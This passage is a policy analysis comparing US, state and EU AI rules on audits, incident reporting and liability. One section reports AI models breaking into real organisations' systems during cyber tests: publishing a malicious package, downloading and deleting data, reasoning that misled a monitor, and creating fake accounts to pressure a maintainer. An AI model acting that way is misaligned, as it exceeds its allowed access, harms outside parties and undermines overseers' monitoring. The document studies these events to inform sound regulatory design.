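| Great American AI Act | An organisation licensed by CAISI | Are its safeguards adequate? |
| FRONTIER Act, July text, large developers | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | Did it follow its framework? |
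| FRONTIER Act, July text, very large developers | An organisation licensed by the Commerce Department | Are its safeguards adequate? |
| Anthropic's October draft | An evaluator that certifies itself | Do its models and practices pose a catastrophic risk? |

The Great American AI Act would have let CAISI license auditors, revoke their licences and set minimum requirements for their work. The FRONTIER Act, which replaced that part of the draft, gives the job to a new Under Secretary of Commerce. In the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, an organisation applying for a licence must submit a plan covering its test methods, its staff's qualifications and how it will keep up with changes in technology. It must also show that it is independent of the AI industry.

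The Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if the models it has verified pose an unacceptable level of catastrophic risk. The verifier can keep its licence by showing that it reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer didn't carry out. A verifier that keeps quiet to please a client therefore risks its business. Fathom, which advocates this approach, argues that competing verifiers will improve their methods if the government can revoke their licences when their work proves inadequate.

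That pressure may build slowly. Catastrophes are rare, so a lenient verifier could keep its licence for years unless officials examine its work before anything goes wrong. Developers would still choose among the licensed organisations, and might choose the least demanding. The threat of losing a licence limits how lenient a verifier can safely be, provided Commerce is willing to revoke one.

Commerce also controls when the duty begins. A very large developer doesn't need a verifier until a year after the department first licenses one that has room for a client. If the department never licensed anyone, this duty would never start, but the yearly compliance audit would still begin.

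Anthropic's draft has no licensing for evaluators. Hashim reports that they could certify themselves and that Commerce could never set standards for them. Bullock expects them to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point." The draft requires evaluators to tell Commerce quickly about an imminent catastrophic risk, but a developer that wanted to avoid such a report could look for an evaluator unlikely to find the risk.

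### Can a developer ignore the auditor?

Bullock pointed out that the Great American AI Act might have left developers free to ignore their auditors' findings. CAISI could perhaps have closed this gap with a rule, but Bullock warned that courts have become sceptical of agencies that read so much into a general grant of power. Bullock therefore wanted a clear duty in the statute. Trahan's office signalled that it might fix the problem.

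The July text of the FRONTIER Act narrows the gap but doesn't clearly close it. It directs the Under Secretary to make rules about "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license", and refers to "corrective action obligations" that also cover a developer's internal use of its models. An agency with those instructions is in a much stronger legal position than CAISI would have been. But the verifier's report contains only "recommended" corrective actions, and the clause on losing a licence implies that some developers won't carry them out. Commerce's rules could require a developer to fix every serious fault or rarely require anything.

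The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the bill, says Commerce would set the licensing criteria and intervene "only when a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Under that approach, a developer with poor safeguards but no such imminent risk might receive little more than a critical report.

The bill's compliance audit has a clearer consequence. According to the Office of Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day. The US Attorney General and participating state attorneys general can enforce the penalty and can also ask a court to order the developer to comply. A finding that a developer broke its framework would therefore have more force than a finding that the framework was too weak.

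Bullock called the July text by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced anywhere, though still flawed. AVERI, an AI auditing research institute, also praised it but wanted Congress to clarify some audit provisions. Both comments appear in *What They're Saying*, a collection of favourable reactions from the Office of Lori Trahan. Because Trahan's later revision sets no binding federal safety standards, a verifier's criticism may be harder to turn into an order.

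### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on who should hire auditors comes from an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013). Gujarat already required many polluting factories to have a yearly outside audit. Each factory chose its auditor and paid it directly, much as AI developers will in Illinois.

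The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator to randomly divide 473 plants into two groups. One group carried on as before. In the other, the researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool. Engineers then revisited a random sample of these plants and repeated the auditors' measurements, a step called a back-check. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

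Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust and soot in chimney smoke. Independent measurements put the true figure at 59 percent. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant had met a standard. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more honestly under the new one, so the problem with the old system wasn't simply that it attracted bad auditors.

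Plants under the new system also cut their emissions by about a fifth of a standard deviation, a measure of how much plants differ from one another, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. Accurate reports don't reduce pollution by themselves, but Gujarat's regulator could close a plant or cut off its electricity, and it tended to reserve these penalties for extreme violations. Accurate reports therefore posed the greatest risk to plants with very high emissions.

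The experiment changed how auditors were assigned, paid and checked all at once, so it can't tell us how much each change contributed. But it does show that a legal duty to hire an outside auditor can produce mostly worthless reports when the audited company controls the auditor's income.

### How far does Gujarat carry over to AI?

The conflict of interest is likely to be at least as bad in AI. An auditor in Gujarat who lost a client could look for another among hundreds of plants. An audit firm that specialises in frontier AI might have five or six possible clients, so losing one could cost it a large part of its income.

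The comparison is weakest on measurement. Two engineers can measure emissions from the same chimney with similar instruments and compare the results with a legal limit, but no instrument measures whether a developer's safeguards are adequate, and two honest experts may disagree. Back-checks could still verify narrower facts. A second team could rerun a random sample of a developer's tests on the same version of the model, or check whether the logs match the published results.

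Random assignment would also be harder, because it needs several qualified auditors and few people outside the developers have the expertise. Some of those people recently worked for one of the companies they would be auditing. Each extra team with access to unreleased models adds a security risk. But a regulator could at least choose the auditor from a short approved list, which would take the decision away from the developer.

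Central payment looks the easiest to copy. Illinois already charges large developers fees to cover the running of SB 315. An amendment could let the state collect audit costs the same way and pay the auditors itself. The added fees would be small for companies of this size.

Even then, honest audits might have less effect in Illinois than in Gujarat, because a $1 million penalty threatens a frontier developer much less than closure threatens a factory.

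### The exceptions in the EU code

Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, considers the Great American AI Act's compulsory outside assessment more onerous than the EU's approach, which lets manufacturers declare that their own products meet the rules. The comparison fits AI products better than general-purpose models, which, as Dunne acknowledges, the EU AI Act treats separately. The voluntary Code of Practice calls for outside evaluation of the riskiest of those models.

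A company that signs the code's safety chapter promises to have qualified, independent evaluators test its model, in addition to its own tests. It can skip the outside evaluators if the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as an existing model that meets the code's conditions for a safe comparison. It can also skip them if it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. For this search, the code suggests a public call open for 20 business days. A company that finds no evaluators must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable.

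Both exceptions are sensible, since outsiders needn't repeat months of work for a minor update and a shortage of experts shouldn't keep every new model off the market. But the company first decides whether an exception applies. It could offer evaluators low pay, little time and restrictive terms, attract few applicants, and then claim a shortage. The code limits this risk by requiring the company to justify not using outside evaluators in its report to the European AI Office. Officials can then challenge the justification, which makes the duty much stronger than if a company could use the exception without telling anyone.

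### The White House deadline of 31 December

The White House accord of September 2026, which the six companies accepted on 3 December, sets the earliest American deadline for hiring an auditor. Stan reports that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. The accord is only "morally binding", a phrase Duball quotes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, so a company can miss the hiring deadline without breaking any law.

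The other deadlines make the first audits harder to interpret. By 31 December, each company must also form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for its technical controls, but it has until 31 January 2027 to set minimum internal standards for those controls. An auditor who started on 1 January could therefore have no agreed standards to check against for a month. By the end of January, each company should also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

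Desai points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. One could hire a firm that helped design its safeguards and ask it only a narrow set of questions. Customers might then take a favourable report as an endorsement of the whole system.

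The companies still have reasons to comply. All six made the promise publicly, and the administration showed in June that it was willing to use export controls against an AI developer. If a developer falsely announced that an independent auditor had checked its protections against catastrophic risk, it could also violate SB 53's ban on misleading statements, and perhaps consumer protection law. Lying about the audit would therefore be legally riskier than openly missing the deadline.

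## What makes an incident reporting duty strong?

An incident reporting duty is strong if it covers the events officials need to hear about, including dangerous ones that haven't yet hurt anyone. Deadlines are easier to compare, but they apply only to events that count as reportable.

Suppose thieves copy a frontier model's weights and nobody is hurt. California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York's RAISE Act will give it 72 hours. Neither law requires a report of this theft, and a shorter deadline wouldn't change that, because both count stolen weights only if the theft "results in death or bodily injury".

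### Which events count

In AGORA's copy of SB 53, any of four events is a critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

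Only the deception clause can apply before anyone is harmed. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that such a clause therefore determines whether a developer has to report an event that has not yet caused harm. Amendments to the bill had narrowed some of the other categories to incidents that result in harm, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

SB 53 also requires a developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident on the list is about to kill or seriously injure someone. This duty applies only to events that already meet the definition of an incident. A developer that expected the thieves to use its stolen model for an attack next week would still have no duty under SB 53 to tell anyone.

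New York's final act, published by the New York State Senate, copies California's list of reportable incidents almost word for word. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 had a wider definition, which covered events such as an escape of model weights or a critical failure of technical controls if they gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The drafters replaced that definition but kept the 72-hour deadline. The New York and California laws therefore cover the same events, although New York would look five times as strict to someone who compared only the deadlines. Illinois also allows 72 hours, and the Future of Privacy Forum groups its definition with those of New York and California.

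The Great American AI Act, the federal draft of June 2026, has California's slower deadlines, but its definition of an incident is wider in one respect. An event could qualify without any death, injury or property loss, so the theft of 1 March would probably be reportable. The draft leaves out the deception clause, however, so a developer might not have to report a model that secretly disabled the developer's monitoring unless that counted as a loss of control.

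The EU AI Act sets a much lower bar for harm, since one death is enough, even if the model led to it only indirectly. But the harm must already have happened. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) also argues that the definition excludes many harms that most people would call serious.

The voluntary Code of Practice turns the act's phrase "without undue delay" into four deadlines for a first report:

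- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations

A cybersecurity breach has a shorter reporting deadline than a death, which is reasonable because an attack may still be spreading. The code lists breaches as a category of incident, but the act's definition doesn't, so a company that hasn't signed the code could argue that it doesn't have to report a breach that causes none of the harms listed in the act.

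| Text | Must harm have happened? | Deadline | What starts the clock? | Who receives the report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Yes, except for deception | 15 days | Discovery of the incident | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes, except for deception | 72 hours | A determination, or facts that support a reasonable belief | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
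| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Yes in the act; the code adds cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days under the code | Awareness of the model's involvement | European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Great American AI Act | No | 15 days | Discovery of the incident | CAISI |

### Whose knowledge starts the clock

California gives developers 15 days to report, counted from "discovering the critical safety incident". A company that records everything its models do but never reads the records may discover nothing, so the 15 days never begin. Where the definition of an incident requires an injury, they also don't begin until the developer learns of the injury, which may happen months later in another country.

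New York's wording is better. The 72 hours can run from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or from when it learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. A court could find that a company knew enough on Monday even if its lawyers didn't reach a conclusion until Friday. The act doesn't specify which moment counts if both occur, but the earlier one is the sensible reading, since otherwise a company could extend its deadline by putting off a decision.

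Even under New York's rule, a developer has to report an incident only after learning the facts, and neither state directly orders it to look for them. That duty comes indirectly from the safety framework, which must describe how a large developer identifies critical safety incidents. If a developer promises in its framework to review test logs weekly, it has to do so, but a vaguer promise may require very little.

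### What the report contains and what officials can do with it

California and New York ask for the same four things in an incident report: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A developer could probably meet these requirements in one paragraph.

Dixon and Frase (2025), of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, propose a fuller list in *AI Incidents*. They say a mandatory report should document components including the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data about the system, the people and organisations affected, and the context in which the incident happened. An official could use the technical data to check whether another company's model has the same fault. California's form lacks even a question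 about which version of the model was involved.

A first report is often wrong because the company is still finding out what happened. Under both state laws, a developer that learns more "may" file an amended report but doesn't have to. A large developer that left a serious error uncorrected might violate the separate ban on misleading statements, but only if the error fell within that ban's narrow subject matter. The EU code instead calls for updates at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

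The powers of the agency that receives incident reports matter as much as the reporting form. California's Office of Emergency Services must review each report and may pass it to other authorities, but SB 53 gives it no power to demand further records or examine the model. The Attorney General can investigate, but a request for information could then lead to a lawsuit. The Great American AI Act would let the head of CAISI order an extra outside audit after an incident. The European Commission can demand documents and evaluate the model.

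Confidentiality makes companies more willing to write frankly, but it limits who can learn from the report. California and New York both exempt incident reports from their public records laws. California will publish anonymised, aggregated information each year from January 2027, and New York will do so from January 2028. Because there are so few frontier developers, a summary that hides which company was involved may have to leave out most of what engineers at rival companies would want to know.

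Neither statute bars officials from using a report against the company that filed it, so a developer that reports an incident might be giving the Attorney General evidence that it broke its own framework.

### Would the Claude break-ins have been reportable?

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic found that its models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests because OpenAI had just disclosed a similar incident. Anthropic announced three incidents on 30 July, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026). In August, Anthropic found a fourth that had happened in January.

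The tests were exercises in which a model tries to break into a fictional target and retrieve a secret. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic described what followed in an assessment published in September:

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public source of software for the Python programming language. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database.
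- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts, then stopped when it realised that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

Nobody is known to have been injured. Anthropic notified the organisations affected. In two of the first three cases, they hadn't noticed the intrusion.

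This table applies each definition to these facts. New York's law and the federal draft weren't in force, so those answers are hypothetical.

| What the text covers | Did it happen? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE: access to weights that causes injury | No | The models entered other organisations' systems, and nobody took Anthropic's weights |
| SB 53 and RAISE: harm from a catastrophic risk that materialised | No | The known damage is far below 50 serious injuries or $1 billion |
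| SB 53 and RAISE: loss of control that causes injury | No | There is no known injury |
| SB 53 and RAISE: deception of the developer | Probably not | Anthropic found no concealment, though some of its evidence is mixed |
| EU AI Act: death, serious harm to health or disruption of critical infrastructure | No | There is no sign of any of these |
| EU AI Act: breach of fundamental rights obligations | Unclear | The bulk download might have broken data protection law if it included Europeans' data |
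| EU AI Act: serious harm to property | Unclear | Deleted records may count as property, but the extent of the loss isn't public |
| EU code: serious cybersecurity breach | Probably | The models attacked real systems and obtained data |
| Great American AI Act: loss of control without injury | Unclear | It depends on what "loss of control" means |

The deception clause is the only part of California's law that might plausibly cover this incident. Anthropic says Claude never tried to conceal evidence of its actions. But Mythos 5 kept writing in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, even though its actions were consistent with knowing that it wasn't. When Anthropic later ran a new type of monitor on the transcript, the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was occurring. Anthropic's study of the model's internal activity also found weak evidence that some of the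 model's statements didn't match its internal state.

A prosecutor could call that reasoning a deceptive technique. Anthropic says the model read the evidence in a biased way because it was trying to finish its task, which isn't obviously deception of Anthropic. The monitor wasn't in use during the incident, so the model can't have subverted it then. The clause's exclusion for evaluations probably wouldn't help Anthropic, because the exercise was designed to measure hacking skill, not to elicit deception. The state would still have to prove that the behaviour showed materially increased catastrophic risk.

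The clause also covers only deception aimed at the developer. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model created fake accounts to pressure a software project's maintainer. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", but the clause would not cover it because the person deceived was outside the company.

It is harder to say whether Anthropic lost control. The EU code describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Anthropic could presumably have shut these models down at any time if it had known what they were doing. But in the ordinary sense of the phrase, a company has lost control of a model that spends 10 to 34 hours on a task and, without the company's knowledge, attacks strangers' computers as part of it. A drafter could avoid this argument by listing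 the observable event: "a model gains access to a computer system that the developer has not authorised it to enter".

The European reporting duty also may not apply at all if the exemption for research and testing covers these exercises. Anthropic first said, in a statement Xinhua reported in July, that it had found no evidence of lasting harm or of theft or exposure of sensitive information. That is hard to reconcile with the September assessment. Both accounts could be true if the data weren't sensitive and the company restored its records, but an authority would need to ask about both points.

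The Next Web reported that the breakouts at Anthropic and Meta didn't trigger California's law. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, which involved hundreds of AI agents, didn't trigger it either, according to Jonathan Snow of the state's Office of Emergency Services. He told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, on the news site Mission Local). But the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, found it "far from clear" whether existing reporting laws covered the Hugging Face breach.

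Anthropic may have sent California a report anyway, since nothing prevents a voluntary one. There is no public record of one, but the confidentiality rules might have kept it from being made public. The public learned of the break-ins because Anthropic chose to announce them.

### Near misses, patterns and harm that can't be undone

*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares SB 53 with the EU act and its code. It also proposes a flowchart of eight criteria for deciding when an incident in one country should involve other countries. The researchers tested the criteria on ten documented AI incidents, and on altered versions of them, to see which ones the criteria would catch.

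One gap they found is that neither law requires developers to report near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but didn't. A developer is well placed to notice that someone has stolen its weights or that a model has given expert help with a biological weapon, but not to confirm that someone later died as a result. A law that requires reports only after confirmed harm therefore depends on the fact the developer is least likely to know. Gomez and colleagues would make certain events reportable immediately, including theft of a dangerous model's weights, expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, and a model's escape from its developer's control.

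The laws also have no way to treat related small incidents as one. Gomez and colleagues suggest grouping events within a set period that have a common cause, such as the same model, dangerous ability or adversary. The Claude break-ins would be easy to group because the same outside partner had built all the faulty exercises. Harm from a chatbot that slightly worsens many users' mental health would be harder to group. Each conversation might look minor, and no single company would see a pattern that ran across several companies' products.

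The third gap is that neither law lets an official or developer treat a moderate incident as urgent because the chance to prevent permanent damage is about to disappear. The EU act uses the word "irreversible" for infrastructure, but only to narrow the category, since the disruption must be both serious and irreversible. When a model's weights are published, for example, there may be no harm on the first day, but after a week of downloads no one can get every copy back.

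Schwab and colleagues found the same three gaps in their study of twenty jurisdictions. This is useful but not fully independent support, because the two teams overlap and belong to the same research programme. The flowchart test was a desk exercise, so it shows that the definitions can miss important events, but not how often developers will encounter such events or whether governments would respond well to the reports.

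Public health law provides a model for requiring reports before a danger is confirmed. Under the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, a government must report an event that may become an international emergency. It must do so within 24 hours of assessing the event if at least two of four criteria are met: the event is serious, it is unusual or unexpected, it could spread across borders, or it might lead to restrictions on travel or trade.

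Gomez and colleagues also want thresholds that people can apply under pressure. An engineer at two in the morning can tell whether a model has reached an outside server, but it would take a lawyer several days to determine whether the model has infringed "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights".

### What crash reports for automated cars show

The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has required makers and operators of automated vehicles to report crashes since June 2021. Its order covers driverless systems and those that assist a human driver. A crash is reportable if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact and the crash had a result listed in the order, such as a death, a trip to hospital or an inflated airbag. Companies must also file monthly reports of less serious crashes involving driverless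 vehicles.

The order is well drafted because the company doesn't have to decide whether its software caused the crash. It only has to check whether the system was on and whether, say, an airbag inflated. The company also can't easily put off the deadline, because the reporting period starts when it receives information about a crash from any source, including a news story or a customer's complaint, even if it hasn't verified the facts. An AI law could copy this rule, so that an outside company's email about a suspicious intrusion would start the reporting period.

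Cruise, then General Motors' driverless-taxi company, was the first serious test of whether companies would report honestly under the order. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise vehicle. The Cruise vehicle hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging.

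Cruise reported on time, so it would have complied with a law that only set deadlines. But the fact it omitted was the most important one for a safety engineer, because it showed that the car had failed to recognize that a person was underneath it. In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay a civil penalty of $1.5 million, submit a plan to improve its compliance, and accept extra reporting requirements for at least two years. That November, it also admitted to submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

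The case was relatively easy to prove because a video from the car showed what had happened. The nearest equivalent for an AI agent is its transcript, the record of its actions and reasoning. SB 53 doesn't require developers to keep transcripts or attach them to incident reports. If Anthropic had told California only that "a model briefly accessed an external system during a test", the statement would have been accurate but incomplete, and an official without the transcript wouldn't have known to ask about the deleted records.

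AI incidents are harder to define than crashes because a model's attack may consist of thousands of small actions rather than one event at a single place and time. A drafter who can't define every dangerous event can still name those that leave clear evidence, such as unauthorised access to an outside system or a copy of the model's weights on an unknown server.

### Would a wider duty flood regulators or discourage candour?

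If every odd action by a model were reportable, officials would receive more reports than anyone could read. Anthropic's second search, for example, covered roughly 481 million transcripts. A first automated scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and a second scan using Claude found the same four incidents and nothing else of similar or worse severity. A duty to report unauthorised entry into real systems might have produced four reports, instead of the 9.2 million that would have come from reporting every flag.

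The vehicle order suggests that a moderately wide definition is manageable. In roughly the first ten months, companies reported 392 crashes involving driver-assistance systems and 130 involving automated driving systems. In 2025 NHTSA trimmed the duty by extending the deadline for serious crashes from one day to five and dropping some minor crashes. An agency that starts with too many reports can see which ones are useless and stop requiring them, but it is much harder to notice that a narrow definition leaves out important incidents.

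The harder objection is that a reporting duty can discourage candour. A company that expects a lawsuit will have lawyers write the report, and they will include as little as the law allows. Staff may also stop looking for incidents they would have to report. Anthropic found its fourth case only because it kept checking after it had announced three. A less careful company would have had less to announce and might have looked safer. NHTSA's figures have the same bias, since a manufacturer whose cars send back detailed data learns of more crashes than a rival whose cars don't.

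Aviation separates learning from blame. Gomez and colleagues point to the international rules on accident investigation, which keep the search for causes apart from questions of liability. In the United States, pilots can also report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA. If the violation was inadvertent and the pilot reports it within ten days, the aviation regulator generally won't impose a penalty. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

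The events of summer 2026 offer some evidence that AI companies will disclose incidents without being forced to. Anthropic announced its break-ins although California's law probably didn't require it to, and two of its victims would otherwise not have known. OpenAI's case is weaker evidence. According to KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, Hugging Face revealed that it had been hacked, and OpenAI said several days later that its models were responsible. There is also no way to count the companies that found an incident and didn't disclose it.

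OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's search. A confidential report to an emergency services office in Sacramento might not have reached Anthropic, which is a good argument for publishing what happened even when the report itself stays confidential.

A law could give developers more protection for reporting near misses than for reporting serious events. It could require a report within 72 hours when a model enters an outside system without permission or someone steals its weights, even if no one is hurt. It could also penalise a company that hides such an event or leaves out an important fact. Less serious near misses could go into a quarterly summary that prosecutors couldn't use as proof of fault. Companies would then have an incentive to classify serious events as near misses, so an official would need the power to inspect a sample of the underlying transcripts. The protection would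 also have to end if a company had known about a fault for months and done nothing.

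## What makes a liability rule strong?

A liability rule is strong if people injured by a model can win their case and the damages make prevention cheaper for the developer than paying. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) points out that the prospect of paying gives a company a direct reason to look for risks and test for them before release. That reason weakens if the company expects victims to lose in court, or if it would go bankrupt long before paying them all.

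### What an injured person must prove

An AI agent doing a routine job for a business customer might break into a clinic's computer system and corrupt the drug records, causing a patient to receive a dangerous dose. The patient could try to sue the developer on three main grounds.

| Ground | What the patient must prove | The developer's likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer failed to take reasonable care, and this caused the injury | "We were as careful as we should have been" |
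| Product liability | The product was defective, and the defect caused the injury | "It was reasonably safe when we sold it" |
| Strict liability for a dangerous activity | The activity caused the injury | "Something else caused it" |

Lawyers often call product liability strict because even a careful developer can lose, but an injured person still has to prove that the product was defective. In many American states, someone who sues over a product's design must show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the danger. For an AI model, that could mean paying experts to explain how the developer should have trained it.

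Under strict liability for dangerous activities, a company that blasts rock with dynamite must pay for the damage it causes even if it took every precaution. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, wants the same rule for the most powerful models when they cause catastrophic harm. It calls proving negligence or a defect "an impossible burden" because a few laboratories hold the evidence. This is an overstatement, since American courts can order a defendant to hand over records. But a plaintiff first needs enough evidence to keep the case from being dismissed, and then enough money to pay someone to read the records.

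Even strict liability requires proof of causation. If a patient received the wrong dose after a nurse consulted a model, the developer might blame the nurse. If a terrorist used a model to plan an attack, the developer could argue that the terrorist would have managed without it, or that a deliberate crime breaks the chain of causation. Courts sometimes reject the argument about deliberate crime when the crime was foreseeable, but it can be very hard to disprove that the terrorist would have managed without the model.

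### What existing law already does

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Some of those lawsuits are under way. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of a chatbot over her teenage son's suicide. A federal court in Florida allowed a product liability claim to proceed in 2025 (UIC Law Library, *AI as a Product*). According to a George Mason University presentation (2026), the case shows that a chatbot may count as a product, rather than merely a service or a form of expression. The court didn't decide whether the chatbot was defective, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

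Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits over alleged harms. The company says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies.

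These cases show that existing law can apply to an AI developer even without an AI safety statute. A state that alleges deception has less to prove than a grieving parent, because it usually doesn't have to show that the deception injured a particular person. But the states' claims are about what OpenAI told the public and how ChatGPT affected its users, whereas the patient in the clinic never used the agent or relied on anything its developer said.

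The main US hacking law does little to help such a patient, because it requires proof of intent, which is hard to attribute to an agent acting on its own. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, warned that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law", Stanciuc reports. An employer is generally liable for wrongs that employees commit on the job, even if the employer was blameless, but software isn't an employee. If the developer and the customer both took reasonable care, the patient may have nobody to sue.

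Courts have also said little about how careful a developer must be. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, said it is unsettled whether developers are legally responsible for securing their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share responsibility for the instructions they give (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*).

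California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. According to the website Humanoid Liability, the law doesn't create strict liability, so an injured person would still have to prove negligence or a defect.

### When a liability section reduces liability

A safety law without a liability section, such as California's *SB 53*, usually leaves ordinary tort law in place. (Tort law covers most civil claims for injury, including the three in the table.) *SB 53* provides for a civil penalty that the Attorney General enforces, but members of the public can't sue for a breach. Whistleblowers can, but Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) explains that they can win only court orders and legal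 fees. New York's RAISE Act doesn't let injured people sue under it either. In both states, someone injured by a model can still sue for negligence.

SB 53 might help victims win lawsuits against AI developers. In California, breaking a safety law can create a presumption of negligence if the victim suffered the kind of harm the law was meant to prevent. If a developer skipped a test it had promised and its model then helped someone carry out a massacre, the victims' lawyers could argue that the presumption applied. The developer would reply that SB 53 is about transparency, and that the missing test wouldn't have prevented the attack.

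The RISE Act (*S. 2081*), which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in the U.S. Senate in 2025, deals only with liability and would reduce it. The bill would protect a developer when a doctor, lawyer or other professional uses its product to serve a client and the product makes an error. To qualify, the developer would have to publish a technical description of the product and a specification of its intended behaviour, and tell professionals about its known limitations. It would then be immune unless it had been reckless or committed wilful misconduct. The immunity would override most claims under state law, but not those for fraud or knowing misrepresentation.

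A patient could still sue the doctor. The bill's reasoning is that professionals already have a duty to understand their tools and need clear information to do so. That makes sense when a doctor ignores a limitation the developer disclosed, but much less sense when the developer carelessly missed a fault that no doctor could have found. The developer would have 30 days to update its documents after discovering a serious new fault, and would lose its immunity only if missing that deadline caused later harm.

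A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it meets stated conditions. Some state bills offer one to companies that follow a recognised risk management framework, according to MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?*. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes safe harbours as attractive because companies that don't fear lawsuits can be open about their practices, and the state can require audits and disclosure in exchange for the protection. This is a poor exchange if the conditions are only paperwork. A better version would protect only developers that pass a demanding outside check, and might shield them only from punitive damages, so that victims still received compensation.

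A clause can also remove liability without mentioning it. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court considered a federal law that barred states from adding "requirements" for certain medical devices. The Court held that "requirements" included duties under tort law, so patients couldn't bring most claims over devices that the government had approved. If Congress licensed AI models and barred additional state requirements, developers might gain the same protection. Adding a sentence that preserves tort claims would prevent this.

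### Clauses that weaken a strict rule

Customers may sign away their rights by accepting a developer's terms, which can limit damages to the fees they have paid or require private arbitration instead of a lawsuit. Those terms wouldn't bind the injured patient, who never agreed to them, but they might stop the business that used the agent from recovering what it had to pay the patient. The Future of Life Institute says developers use such contracts to push liability onto smaller companies that can't test or fix the model. The Institute's separate proposal on product liability (2026) would void these contracts.

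SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, took a similar approach. Its final text required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harms and voided contracts that shifted liability for a violation onto customers. In some circumstances, it also required courts to disregard corporate structures that affiliated companies had designed to avoid liability. In judging a developer's care, a court could consider whether its safety protocol was worse than those of comparable developers. Having the industry's weakest protocol would therefore have been risky, though a good one wouldn't have guaranteed protection from liability.

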